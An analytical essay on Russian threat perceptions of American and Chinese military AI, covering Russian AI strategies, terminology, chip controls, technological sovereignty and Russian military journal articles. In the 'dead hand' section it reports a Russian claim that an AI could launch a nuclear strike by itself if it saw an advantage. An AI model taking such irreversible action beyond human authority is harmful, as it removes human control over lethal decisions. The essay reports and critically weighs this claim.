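# How Russia's view of American and Chinese AI and information warfare drives military AI competition

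## Terms, authors and sources in Russian military thinking on AI

The armed forces of the United States, China and Russia use artificial intelligence (AI), or plan to, in drones and missiles, intelligence analysis, and command and control (the people, procedures and systems by which commanders direct their forces). Russia's AI sector is smaller than those of the other two countries, and Russian officers and officials watch American and Chinese work closely. How they interpret that work influences what Russia builds. Scholars of international relations use the term "threat perception" for what a state's leaders and analysts believe about a rival's intentions and capabilities, whether or not those beliefs are true.

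In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) argue that Russian strategists both respect and worry about other countries' technology, above all that of the United States and China. They wrote the study at CNA, a research organisation near Washington that does much of its work for the US military. In their account, older worries feed this one. Russians fear a surprise attack that would cripple the country, and the growing power of information over their own population. The security establishment and much of the public have also long assumed that the United States wants to keep Russia weak and would gladly see different leaders in Moscow. If this is right, Russian officers interpret news of an American AI programme according to long-held beliefs about American intentions.

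Edmonds and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 speech by Yuri Borisov, then deputy defence minister, who declared that cyber wars were already a reality and that victory in them depended on AI. The speech shows alarm about cyber conflict, but the source of that alarm is less clear. Samuel Bendett, one of the CNA team, later wrote a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) finds Russian thinking on AI consistent with that of other major powers facing a more complex battlefield, which suggests that Russia's interest in military AI need not come from a peculiarly Russian fear. Both explanations may be partly true, and weighing them depends a good deal on who wrote the Russian texts and for whom.

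### Who speaks for Russia

The president's words carry by far the most weight. Pavel Luzin and Evgeny Roshchin, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), hypothesize that Russian institutions shape their contributions to express views that the president and his close allies have already set, rather than developing independent strategic positions as a Western reader might expect. They add that nobody below the president appears to have the power to settle the large trade-offs that military reform would require.

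The Security Council, a body of senior officials, stands next to him. Luzin and Roshchin regard it as the main forum for strategic decisions. Its most vocal figures have been Nikolai Patrushev, its secretary from 2008 to 2024, and Dmitry Medvedev, its deputy chairman. Other agencies and loyal commentators must follow the line set by their statements to keep their influence. Edmonds and colleagues record that Patrushev suggested in 2019 that AI and other new technologies might do as much damage as weapons of mass destruction. His remark therefore set the tone for officials further down, but it is poor evidence about any particular system.

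The Defence Ministry has the more practical authority because it runs the research institutes and buys the weapons. It announced a department for AI in April 2021 and adopted a concept for AI in weapons in July 2022. The General Staff, the military's central planning body, also has research centres, and Luzin and Roshchin think it likely that these centres drafted the nuclear doctrines of 2020 and 2024. Some of the people in uniform who write theory also write policy, though an outsider can rarely tell which draft led to which decision.

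Their public outlet is the journal *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*). According to the catalogue of the Max Planck Digital Library, it dates from 1918, is directly subordinate to the General Staff, and was secret until 1989. During the Cold War its covers carried a stamp reserving it for generals, admirals and officers. Now anyone can read it free online. Bartles (2021), in *Defining Russian Military Science*, warns against reading every article as a statement of doctrine, although the catalogue describes the journal as a vehicle for Soviet and Russian military doctrines. Senior officers and military academics write most of the articles, and they speak for themselves, much as an American colonel does in an American journal. One dictionary compiled from twenty years of the journal contains seven different definitions of "strategy". Bartles recommends that analysts use the articles to identify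 the outer limits of a range of Russian views.

Within that range, an author's rank and post still matter. Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who heads the General Staff's academy, wrote in the journal in January 2021 that self-learning AI would be an important direction for the armed forces, in everything from weapons management to strategic forecasting. Major General Vasily Burenok, a reserve officer, once headed the Defence Ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, which studies the development and procurement of weapons, and later led the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, points out that Burenok had earlier led research on using precision strikes to manage escalation, and that the idea later entered doctrine. Burenok's April 2021 article on AI therefore deserves more attention than its formal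 status suggests.

Civilian think tanks have the least authority. The Russian International Affairs Council and the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy supply many of the experts whom foreigners meet at conferences and Russians see on television. These experts disagree, sometimes sharply, over questions such as whether Russia should threaten nuclear use more openly. But Luzin and Roshchin judge that hawks and moderates alike mostly justify decisions that the Kremlin has already announced. The experts' essays are a good guide to which arguments are respectable in Moscow, but they reveal little about what the General Staff is planning.

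### The public milestones

Accounts of Russian AI policy tend to begin with a remark Vladimir Putin made on 1 September 2017: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) took this translation from the state-funded broadcaster RT. Putin was speaking at a nationwide school lesson. Kremlin.ru's *[Putin at] National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) describes an event for the first day of term, with videos about icebreakers and a space launch centre, which the organisers expected more than a million children to watch online. AP's *Putin* (2017) also reports a part of his remarks that later quotations often omit, in which he said it was strongly undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. He was promoting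 science to schoolchildren, not announcing an arms programme, but the worry about a foreign monopoly reappeared in official documents.

Putin signed the first national AI strategy, which runs to 2030, on 10 October 2019. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Most of the strategy concerns civilian life, such as medical diagnosis, schooling, the supply of trained staff and the cost of public services, and national security is one goal among several. But the strategy also states that a few leading participants in the world market were acting to secure dominance and raising barriers against everyone else. This complaint is commercial and names no country, but it resembles the belief that stronger powers mean to hold Russia back. The strategy's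 binding principles include technological sovereignty, the policy goal of not depending on foreign states for critical technology.

Putin announced a revised AI strategy in November 2023 and, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*, put research on generative AI and large language models first. The decree followed on 15 February 2024. DataGuidance's *Russia* lists "large generative models" among the terms the decree defines. The state news agency TASS counted about 40 pages of changes, including a now explicit complaint about restrictions by "unfriendly countries" and an admission that Russia lacked computing capacity, skilled people and mature AI products of its own. The strategy aimed to increase annual AI services from 12 billion roubles in 2022 to at least 60 billion (about $656 million at the 2024 exchange rate) in 2030, and the yearly number of AI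 graduates from 3,000 to 15,500.

In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI development. Its tasks range from foundation models to electronic components and the electricity supply for data centres, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. On 26 November 2026 he proposed updating the national AI strategy again. The Moscow business daily Kommersant reported in *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) that the strategy runs to 2036, and that Putin argued AI has reached a qualitatively different level of independence, which policy must take into account.

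### What the words mean

Russian writers use several terms for the introduction of computers into war, and do not use them consistently. Automation means that machines carry out tasks by rules fixed in advance. Intellectualization is the Russian military term for introducing AI that learns, adapts and helps to make decisions under uncertainty. Burenok insists on the difference and complains of a "fashionable tendency" in the Russian press and in military writing to call almost any programmed device AI. He fears that the confusion will draw effort away from real AI, which is far harder to build. He counts a system as AI only if it can learn for itself and cope with situations its programmers did not foresee.

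Edmonds and colleagues found no official definition of intellectualization. They quote a 2020 article from *Military Thought* that links the word to AI that can perform creative functions usually considered human, and a 2008 description that links it to databases that human experts fill in advance. Burenok would probably call the 2008 version automation. So a Russian manufacturer that advertises a weapon with AI may be referring to decades-old technology.

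Russian strategists hope that AI will help air defence systems, such as the short-range Pantsir and the long-range S-500, detect and respond to attacks faster. As a much simplified example, suppose engineers give a battery this rule: if an object flies above a certain speed, heads for the protected site and sends no friendly signal, treat it as hostile and assign it a missile. The battery can apply the rule in a fraction of a second, but a slow plastic drone will get past it every time until an engineer rewrites the rule. Suppose instead that the engineers train a computer on many thousands of radar tracks, each labelled "bird", "airliner", "missile" or "drone", and it learns which combinations of speed, height and radar echo go with each label. After the first raids by slow drones, they add the new tracks and train it again, and it begins to recognise them. The engineers don't have to write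 a new rule, but they can't easily read the one the computer has learned. The 2019 strategy acknowledges that the workings of neural networks are extremely difficult to interpret, and gives this as one reason why people distrust them.

Autonomy, a separate matter, is a system's ability to perform functions, including selecting targets, without further human input. The simple rule-following battery could fire with no soldier involved, while the one that learns might only display a suggestion. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, defines it a little differently, as handing human tasks to machines without detailed rules, which makes the result less predictable. She also observes that Russia has done better at automated and remotely controlled weapons than at machine learning. Burenok's article suggests one reason why command is harder to hand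 over to machines than a weapon is. He argues that combat situations do not repeat themselves, so nobody can write algorithms for all of them, and that headquarters automation has so far only prepared information for the commander's decision.

The remaining terms describe the contest that AI is supposed to influence. Information confrontation is the Russian term for a constant struggle between states over information, in peace and in war. It has a technical side, which concerns networks and data, and a psychological side, which concerns people's minds. Military writers hope that AI will bring information superiority on the battlefield, which means knowing more than the opponent, and knowing it sooner, while disrupting what the opponent knows. Correlation of forces is the Soviet and Russian method of comparing the total strength of two sides, with weights for quality as well as numbers. An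 officer using it must decide how much extra weight to give a drone unit whose software finds targets faster, and a high estimate of foreign AI will make Russia look weaker in the comparison.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power can gain by striking first and none expects to be struck first. It depends on the second strike, meaning retaliation with whatever forces survive an attack. Russian analysts are therefore interested in any technology that might help an enemy find and destroy missiles on the ground, even if its owner developed it for another purpose.

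### Inferring beliefs from open texts

Outsiders do not attend the meetings where Russian leaders discuss these subjects. Edmonds and colleagues spent a year collecting laws, official statements, product information, conference papers, military journals and news reports in Russian, and published more than twenty newsletters during that time. They could use official documents for their chapters on government but had to rely more on the Russian press for the military chapter. They caution that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia may not understand it, and they consulted CNA's own AI specialists about the technical significance of what they found. An analyst looks for recurring claims in such a collection, checks the rank of the people making them, and compares the claims with budgets, tests and purchases. American defence money paid for the CNA study and for the work of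 Luzin and Roshchin. The funding is no reason to dismiss either, but the sponsors had an obvious interest in Russian threats.

Much of the material is also meant to influence its audience. Luzin and Roshchin treat the harshest statements by Patrushev and Medvedev as signals to the West and to Russians at home, and they doubt whether Medvedev believes everything he says. Weapons announcements are also aimed at customers. Nadibaidze quotes Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian think tank PIR Center, who in 2017 called combat robots a promising export and a sign that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. In his 2024 paper for CNAS, Bendett notes that the war in Ukraine has exposed a wide gap between what Russia says its forces can do and what they can actually do, and he expects a similar gap in AI.

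A research institute that advises on weapons procurement stands to gain work when the ministry worries about foreign weapons. Its staff may sincerely share that worry, so it is hard to tell self-interest from belief. Nadibaidze adds that the usual account of an AI race, which tends to cite the 2017 quotation, omits Russia's long border, its shrinking pool of recruits and its wish to count as a great power. An officer who wants AI for any of these reasons may still find that citing the American threat is the argument most likely to get him funding.

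Writing about foreign armies can also be a way to criticise Russia's own. Luzin and Roshchin find that Russian military authors avoid contradicting the official line and veil their criticism. A long, admiring description of an American command network may therefore be simply a report on the Americans, or a colonel's way of telling his superiors that the Russian network does not work. Omissions are just as hard to interpret. Burenok names both the United States and China as leaders of a new technological race, but describes only American programmes and, as Fink notes, avoids comparing them with Russian ones.

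A view that recurs across institutions is therefore stronger evidence when authors are free to disagree, as they were in 2021 over how far to trust machines. Hostility to the United States, by contrast, is close to compulsory in Russian official writing, so one more article that asserts it adds little.

Secrecy limits the sources further. Cyber operations have always been highly classified, which may be why Edmonds and colleagues found plenty of Russian writing on information confrontation but much less on AI's role in it. The Defence Ministry's 2014 robotics programme is also classified. Bendett reports that there has been less public data on Russian military AI since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Luzin and Roshchin, in their paper for CEPA, find Russian military thinkers arguing that the country must isolate itself further from the rest of the world, at least in information.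 The most open discussion therefore dates from 2018 to 2021, before the full-scale war tested any of its ideas. Where later texts differ, their authors may have changed their minds, or they may be allowed to publish less.

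## The belief that the United States wants Russia weak

According to Edmonds and colleagues, Russian officials who accuse the United States of hostility believe that it wants a weak Russia with new leaders. These officials think Washington also hopes to change the attitudes of ordinary Russians so that the country goes along with American aims elsewhere in the world. Someone who believes this can see a trade barrier, an opposition rally and a foreign social network as instruments of a single American policy.

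Putin endorsed this view on 2 July 2021, when he approved *On the National Security Strategy of the Russian Federation* (2021), the basic document of Russian security planning. The strategy refers to "a deliberate policy to contain the Russian Federation" and accuses unfriendly countries of exploiting Russia's social and economic problems to "destroy its internal unity" and radicalise protest. Patrushev had used almost the same words in March. The Moscow Times' *New National Security Strategy Is a Paranoid's Charter* (2021) quotes him telling a Russian newspaper that the West was trying to "radicalize the protest movement" in order to contain Russia. According to the NATO Defense College, Patrushev's own Security Council submitted the strategy to Putin, so both official statements of the belief may come from the same office.

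Russia's wording became blunter after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Concept of the Foreign Policy of the Russian Federation* (2023) accuses the United States and its "satellites" of waging a new type of hybrid war "aimed at weakening Russia in every possible way", including its economic and technological capabilities. It also states, in the same paragraph, that Russia does not consider itself an enemy of the West.

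### The events Russian officials cite

NATO's enlargement is the oldest argument for this belief. The alliance admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including the three Baltic states, which had been Soviet republics. These countries had asked to join, mostly because they feared Russia. The 2021 strategy mentions only the resulting build-up of NATO's military infrastructure near Russian borders. It also cites the American retreat from arms control, a grievance that dates from 2002, when the United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty.

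The "colour revolutions" tied foreign policy more closely to Putin's own position. Crowds forced out governments after disputed elections in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. American agencies and foundations had paid for election monitors and civic groups in these countries, and Moscow concluded that Washington had directed the uprisings. Russian military theorists then built this idea into their account of war. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) describes how the theorists developed concepts such as "controlled chaos", in which a state combines covert, non-military and military pressure to achieve political ends. Before 2022, some no longer treated armed struggle as the defining element of war. The 2021 strategy lists instigating colour revolutions among the criminal attacks on the constitutional order that the state must suppress.

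Western governments imposed sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and far heavier ones in 2022, which suggests that they were responding to Russia's actions. Russia's 2023 foreign policy concept instead calls the anti-Russian policy "longstanding" and the war in Ukraine a "pretext" for stepping it up. *An anti-colonial alliance with the Global South* (2023), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, points out that the concept is more than forty pages long but refers directly to the war only once, describing it as measures to defend Russia's interests.

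Russia's official language was less hostile in 2016. Putin signed an earlier foreign policy concept that November, three weeks after Donald Trump won his first presidential election. According to PISM's *The Russian Federation’s New Foreign Policy Concept* (2017), it envisaged opportunities for cooperation with the new administration. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Updated Foreign Policy Strategy Is Revealingly Delusional* (2023) adds that the 2016 text still held out the prospect of closer cooperation with NATO and the EU. By 2021, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Russia had officially labeled the United States and some of its allies unfriendly, and its strategists counted American internet companies and the dollar among the tools used to contain Russia. Either the belief hardened over those five years or officials saw less reason to keep quiet about it.

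### How the belief absorbs new evidence

A Russian interpretation of a remark about the Minsk agreements illustrates this belief. France and Germany helped negotiate the agreements of 2014 and 2015, which were meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine. In December 2022 Angela Merkel, the former German chancellor, told the newspaper Die Zeit that the 2014 agreement had been an attempt to give Ukraine time, and that Ukraine had used the time to grow stronger. A text from Russia's Diplomatic Academy presents this as a public admission that Merkel and the former French president François Hollande never meant to carry out their obligations. Merkel's words allow that reading but do not require it, because a politician defending an old compromise after a war has broken out might well emphasise the time it gained.

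The assumption also extends to policies that hardly concern Russia. The 2021 strategy describes foreign attention to climate change as a pretext for keeping Russian companies out of export markets and holding back Russian industry. Climate rules may well hurt a country that exports oil, gas and steel, but they also hurt other exporters.

Suppose a Russian analyst gives even odds to two explanations of American policy: either Washington has a standing plan to keep Russia weak, or it wants to deprive the Russian army of electronics because of the war in Ukraine. He would expect controls on chip exports with a probability of 90 per cent if the plan exists and 80 per cent if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, news of the controls should raise his confidence in the plan only from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent,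 because the controls were nearly as likely either way. An analyst who already takes the plan for granted skips this comparison. He treats the controls as part of the plan and then cites them as evidence that it exists, which is circular.

Bazavluk and Kovalev (2025) observe in *Information Warfare in a Multipolar World* that states often take an offer of dialogue as a sign of weakness or a planned manoeuvre. Anyone who reads American offers this way will not count them as evidence against a plan to weaken Russia, and almost no other evidence could change their mind.

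### Chip controls as Washington and Moscow describe them

Restrictions on chips are easy to see as an attempt to weaken Russia as a whole, because chips have many uses. The same processor can train software that analyzes medical scans or software that finds vehicles in drone footage. A government cannot track every processor after it is sold, so to keep them from the Russian army it must also keep them from Russian hospitals and banks.

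The United States restricted exports of semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment to Russia on the day of the invasion in February 2022. The rules also covered many goods made abroad with American technology, including chips from Taiwan. That August, the United States told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that the company would need a licence to sell its most advanced processors to China or Russia, citing the risk that the two countries' armed forces would use them. President Joe Biden had described a broader aim when he announced the February sanctions, promising to impair Russia's ability to compete in a high-tech economy.

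Bazavluk and Kovalev, who work at a Moscow research institute and at the Russian Presidential Academy, give the Russian view of "decoupling", the separation of one country's technology from another's. They treat it as a technical method of information confrontation. Their account begins with American measures against China, which Barack Obama's administration started and Trump's escalated into a "technological war" over companies such as Huawei. The sanctions of 2022 then cut Russia off from Intel, AMD and Taiwanese manufacturers. They see the invasion of Ukraine as only accelerating a break already under way, and controls on sales to Beijing and Moscow as parts of one campaign to protect American dominance.

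Bazavluk and Kovalev also cite the military analyst A. A. Bartosh, who claimed in 2024 that Washington would break Russia up and place it under outside control, then gain control of China, and then extend its influence over India and other Eurasian states. They find "a similar logic" in official American strategies. Their evidence is that these documents name Russia and China as threats and competitors to be contained, but most rivals' defence planning does the same. Nothing they cite shows a plan to dismember Russia, so that part of their argument rests on the belief that the United States wants Russia weak.

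Putin draws a more practical lesson. At a Moscow conference on AI on 26 November 2026, he warned that Russia must not again find itself in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working, RIA Novosti reported. He added that it would be no less dangerous if foreigners secretly used the software for their own ends. As proof, he recalled that "our partners" had simply left and put Russian enterprises in difficulty. Many foreign companies did leave in 2022, some because the law required it and others to protect their reputations or because payments and deliveries had become too hard. By speaking of a button, Putin treats these separate decisions as one. Still, a factory manager who has lost a supplier has reason to want a different one, whether or not he believes in an American plan.

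### Technological sovereignty

Russia's policy of technological sovereignty predates the 2022 controls. The 2021 strategy describes foreign information technology as a vulnerability in critical infrastructure, and calls for prioritizing Russian products and ending critical dependence on imported technology. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Putin had argued in 2020 that AI was a military priority because it could counter American and NATO advantages. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly* reports that when he promised a new AI strategy in November 2023, he called the monopolistic dominance of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable. Officials expected Russia to be cut off from foreign technology, and the policy looked prescient when Russia's decision to invade Ukraine led to that cut-off.

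By 2026 the policy had become a set of demands on developers. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) describes an April meeting on linking AI to national defence. At the meeting, Putin asked for Russian developers to build and train foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents, without relying on foreign libraries of algorithms. This is a heavy demand because most AI developers worldwide start from shared software that programmers in several countries maintain, and many smaller companies also start from a finished model published by someone else.

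A government bill of June 2026 was less restrictive. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, developers must build a "sovereign" model entirely in Russia, while a "national" model may include open-source components as long as a Russian developer determines its essential characteristics. Both must store and process their data in Russia. In return, developers get priority access to state support, and the government plans to introduce the models first in critical infrastructure. Interfax (2026) reported in late July that the law had been published with both categories and applies to models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), a low threshold by current standards.

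SecurityLab, a Russian technology site, judged that the state-controlled bank Sber fitted the sovereign category and the internet company Yandex the national one. Smaller firms are less likely to qualify. CNews wrote in August that far from all AI companies would be able to obtain national status. A start-up that adapts a published Chinese model to Russian would have to show that its own engineers had determined the important features of the adapted model. The money and guaranteed customers will probably go to a few large companies, giving them a reason to agree that dependence on foreigners is dangerous.

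The open-source allowance also shows a limit to the policy. In his CNAS report, Bendett expected Russia to rely on China for AI technology as American pressure cut off other sources. Russian officials complain much less about that dependence. If they distrusted all foreign suppliers equally, they would worry about a Chinese button too, so their idea of technological sovereignty seems to depend a good deal on how they judge American intentions.

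### Is the belief true, useful or both?

The belief is partly true, because American policy has openly aimed to limit Russian military power since 2022. In April 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, said the United States wanted Russia weakened enough that it could not repeat what it had done in Ukraine. A month earlier Biden had said in Warsaw that Putin could not remain in power, though the White House quickly explained that he was not calling for regime change. These remarks give Russian suspicion some basis, but they do not establish that the same aims guided American policy before the war or would outlast it. Austin tied the weakening of Russia to the invasion, and the official Russian account omits that condition.

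The belief is also convenient for the people who hold it. The 2021 strategy acknowledges that crime remains high in some areas and that Russians increasingly want social justice and a stronger fight against corruption. These are domestic reasons to protest, yet the strategy also attributes unrest to destructive forces at home and abroad that exploit such difficulties. The authorities can then see a demonstrator against corruption as an instrument of a foreign power and treat him as one. The same attitude appears in the footnotes to Bazavluk and Kovalev's paper. Where it mentions the RAND Corporation, Freedom House and the Soros foundations, the journal's editors add notes that the Russian state has declared these organisations or their work "undesirable".

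Western analysts disagree about how much of this is sincere. OSW thinks a key purpose of the 2023 concept is to present Russia as an innocent victim. Pavel Baev of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, in *New Decree on Foreign Policy Fails to Hide Russia's Falsity* (2023), sees an attempt to beguile the countries of the Global South, though he also thinks the Kremlin has a distorted worldview. Ian Hill, a retired New Zealand diplomat, thinks more of it is sincere. In *Russia's National Security Strategy*, he describes a regime full of suspicion and insecurity, and recalls Putin's words after the Beslan school siege in 2004: "The weak get beaten." Spending is better evidence of sincerity than rhetoric, and Russia is replacing foreign software with costlier or inferior domestic products. This suggests that its fear of dependence, at least, is real. It is weaker evidence that the Kremlin believes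 in the supposed plan to dismember the country.

Open dissent inside Russia is rare. Leonid Ivashov, a retired colonel general and long-standing critic of NATO, published an appeal against war with Ukraine shortly before the invasion. He argued that outside threats existed but were not critical, that NATO was not building up its forces, and that the chief danger was the way Russia was governed. Public criticism has been milder since then. *Rules for a Game without Rules* (2023), an article in the Moscow journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, objects only that the new foreign policy concept cannot by itself cover Russia's needs in a fast-changing world. It does not dispute the belief that the United States wants Russia weak.

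### After Trump's return

Trump's second term was a rough test of the belief. If Russian hostility had been mainly a response to Biden, it should have faded after Trump returned to office in January 2025, reopened talks with Moscow and met Putin in Alaska that August.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has spoken more warmly of the Trump administration than any Russian minister did of Biden's. Sputnik Türkiye's *Lavrov* (2026) reports that on 26 November 2026 he said the United States under Trump was willing to talk despite sanctions and disagreements, and contrasted it with Europe. At a forum in Doha on 5 December, he thanked the Trump administration for understanding the root causes of the war, according to the state broadcaster Vesti.

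But Lavrov also told the Doha audience that Russia was "not naive". RIA Novosti reported his complaints that Trump kept extending Biden's sanctions, and that after the Alaska summit Washington had also sanctioned the oil companies Lukoil and Rosneft and was trying to push them out of world markets. He had been making similar complaints for months. In September, Vesti reported him saying that the sanctions hardly matched the mood of the negotiations, and in November Vedomosti reported that many contradictions remained between the two countries. Bazavluk and Kovalev predicted in 2025 that Trump's protectionism would probably intensify the information confrontation.

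Lavrov's complaint fits the belief, since presidents change and the pressure stays. It fits the rival explanation about as well, because the sanctions were a response to the war and the two sides were still negotiating over the war in September 2026. Russian officials now distinguish between a president they can talk to and a state they expect to keep working against them. This change in tone has had little visible effect on Russia's approach to AI. In the November speech in which he warned about the button, Putin recalled his old remark about AI and ruling the world, according to Anadolu Agency's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı*. He now thinks that having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority, and that Russia needs its own models. Russian law requires the government to adjust the national security strategy every six years,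 so a new text is due in 2027. If its drafters drop the reference to a "deliberate policy to contain" Russia, that will be stronger evidence of a change of mind than anything Lavrov has said so far.

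## How Russian military writers read American AI

A Russian officer who assumes that Washington wants his country weak still needs to know what American AI can do to it. Vasily Burenok's April 2021 article in *Military Thought* is one of the few serious attempts to work this out from before the full-scale war. Fink, who reviewed it, contrasts it with the breathless coverage of new weapons in the Russian media. But Burenok judges Russian claims about AI more strictly than he judges American programmes.

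### Burenok on what the Americans are building

Burenok counts a system as true AI only if it can learn and rewrite its own software to deal with situations that nobody foresaw. An AI that does a single job could still qualify, because he thinks a system with a person's range would cost too much and work less efficiently.

He lists nine areas of use, several of them routine. AI could monitor equipment, predict accidents, plan deliveries of spare parts, and read technical documents to suggest what future weapons should look like. It could also run robots, combine reconnaissance from many sources, draft commands, forecast an enemy's actions, and search computer networks for weaknesses. He includes online propaganda and counter-propaganda, including the use of bots, under information warfare.

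Burenok then describes a "new technological race". He says the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI through the armed forces, coordinates American projects. In his account, the Americans want military systems that learn for themselves and ways to counter an enemy's autonomous weapons. They also want to use AI in cyber operations and online propaganda, and to have algorithms collect material for "discrediting the actions of a country, its government, party leaders, and movements".

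The charge about propaganda has some basis. In 2022 Meta removed a network of fake accounts and linked it to people associated with the American military. But the Pentagon's AI centre began with projects such as predicting when helicopters would need repair, and Fink's review mentions no evidence from Burenok that discrediting governments was a main purpose of American military AI. Burenok counts online propaganda and bots among the ordinary military uses of AI, so he may have expected the Americans to use them because he thought any modern army would.

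Few American systems of 2021 would have passed Burenok's test. The Pentagon started the best-known American system, Project Maven, in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Engineers trained the software on labelled images and retrained it when it made mistakes, but it did not program itself for situations its makers had not foreseen. Burenok complains that Russians call such limited systems AI, yet he accepts that the Americans are on their way to real AI.

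Other Russian academics have been more sceptical. *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*, an article in a journal of Moscow's RUDN University, concludes that most military AI so far is an advanced form of automation and that no country's use of it yet amounts to a military innovation. Burenok sees an American office integrating everything, but the RUDN article finds too many agencies and too little coordination. It notes that the United States has not announced any tests of lethal autonomous weapons that use AI. Its account of the Pentagon is itself out of date, because it treats the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as a working body. The Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office in 2022.

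Burenok's alarm about American progress led him to call for both research and caution. He was wary of handing decisions to machines, and ended the April article by warning that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour were taking a very risky path. Later that year he published a second article on eight problems that military AI raises for humanitarian law.

### "Global strike" and the American "dead hand"

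According to Edmonds and colleagues, three colonels, Galkin, Koliandra and Stepanov, had argued in the same journal in January 2021 that Russia must build AI into its decision-making to protect itself against the American concept of "global strike". As the Pentagon defines it, this means hitting a target anywhere in the world with a conventional weapon within about an hour. Russian commanders would have only what remained of that hour after the first warning to recognise the attack, protect their forces and plan a reply. Software that sorted the incoming data could save them minutes.

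The colonels wanted Russian AI to counter American missiles, and American AI is hardly part of their argument. The fear of a disarming strike is much older than the technology. When they wrote, the United States had not yet fielded a hypersonic missile for such a strike, so they were preparing for a capability they expected it to acquire.

American AI matters more in Russian military writers' discussion of nuclear weapons, which includes a clear case of selective reading. In August 2019 the American defence website *War on the Rocks* published "America Needs a Dead Hand" by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who did not speak for the Pentagon. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving an American president too little time to respond to an attack. The United States might therefore need an AI system that could detect an attack and direct a response according to decisions made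 in advance. Their title borrowed the nickname of Perimeter, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

The following month Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected the idea. He was in charge of spreading AI through the American armed forces and strongly favoured doing so, except in nuclear command and control. The trade publication *Breaking Defense* reported his answer under the headline "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control".

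The Russian article appeared about sixteen months later. It claimed that most studies suggest an AI could launch a nuclear strike if it saw an advantage. It cited "America Needs a Dead Hand" and a 2018 RAND Corporation report on AI and the risk of nuclear war, and acknowledged that Americans disagreed. But as Edmonds and colleagues point out, it did not mention Shanahan. An officer who relied on the journal would have learned that Americans were proposing an automated nuclear response, but not that the Pentagon's most senior AI official had rejected the idea.

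The colonels may have missed Shanahan's remarks, which appeared in the trade press, or they may have known of them and given them little weight. Someone who thinks American officials hide their intentions will find an unofficial proposal more revealing than an official denial. Leaving the remarks out does not seem to have changed the colonels' advice, though. They wanted AI to analyse the geopolitical and military situation but people to make the final decision on nuclear use, which was close to Shanahan's position.

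### Why the American network became the yardstick

Russian writers on military command often measure their own systems against Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a Pentagon project meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the American armed services. Texts from 2021 call it JADC2 because "Combined", which refers to allies, was added later.

Suppose a navy radar detects a missile launcher on a coast, and the best-placed weapon belongs to the army. Without a common network, the ship's crew reports to a naval headquarters, which contacts an army headquarters, which passes the coordinates to a battery. The launcher may have moved by then. With a common network, the radar sends its data to a shared system, where software compares the available weapons and suggests the army battery. A commander then approves the shot. The force can hit targets it would previously have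 lost, without more powerful weapons.

Russian officers have good reasons to care about battlefield information. Edmonds and colleagues write that the Soviet army had enormous firepower but struggled to "see" the battlefield, and that Russian reconnaissance performed poorly again in the 2008 war with Georgia. Russian analysts also studied the American campaigns fought since the Cold War and concluded that better information had helped decide them. They adopted the American term "network-centric warfare" and defined it as joining every level of command, down to the individual serviceman, in a single network.

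The American project also resembles what Russia was already trying to build. Soviet engineers began developing automated control systems for the armed forces in the 1960s. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian authors hope AI will give commanders a "Unified Information Space" with more reliable information in real time. A Russian specialist can therefore compare the two countries' systems part by part. Galkin and his co-authors went further, suggesting that if a country joined its separate AI systems in one environment, the systems could begin to form their own kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.

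The comparison is less exact than it looks, because CJADC2 was mostly a plan for years. The Pentagon announced a first, minimal version only in February 2024. Russian systems will always seem backward beside an American plan that assumes everything works, but Russian sellers have also made use of how their systems look rather good beside an American failure. At an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2021, Russia's state arms exporter showed a command system for artillery and rocket units. Edmonds and colleagues describe a Russian article about the fair that compared the system favourably with Future Combat Systems, a cancelled US Army programme, and claimed that the Americans had had to start again with JADC2.

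Vadim Kozyulin, who now works at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made a similar comparison in slides dated April 2026. He credits Russia's National Defence Management Centre in Moscow with 236 petabytes of storage and a computing speed of 16 petaflops, compared with 12 petabytes and 5 petaflops for its Pentagon counterpart. The figures are undated, but the world's fastest supercomputer passed 1,000 petaflops in 2022. Storage and computing speed also don't show whether a battery at the front receives its coordinates in time.

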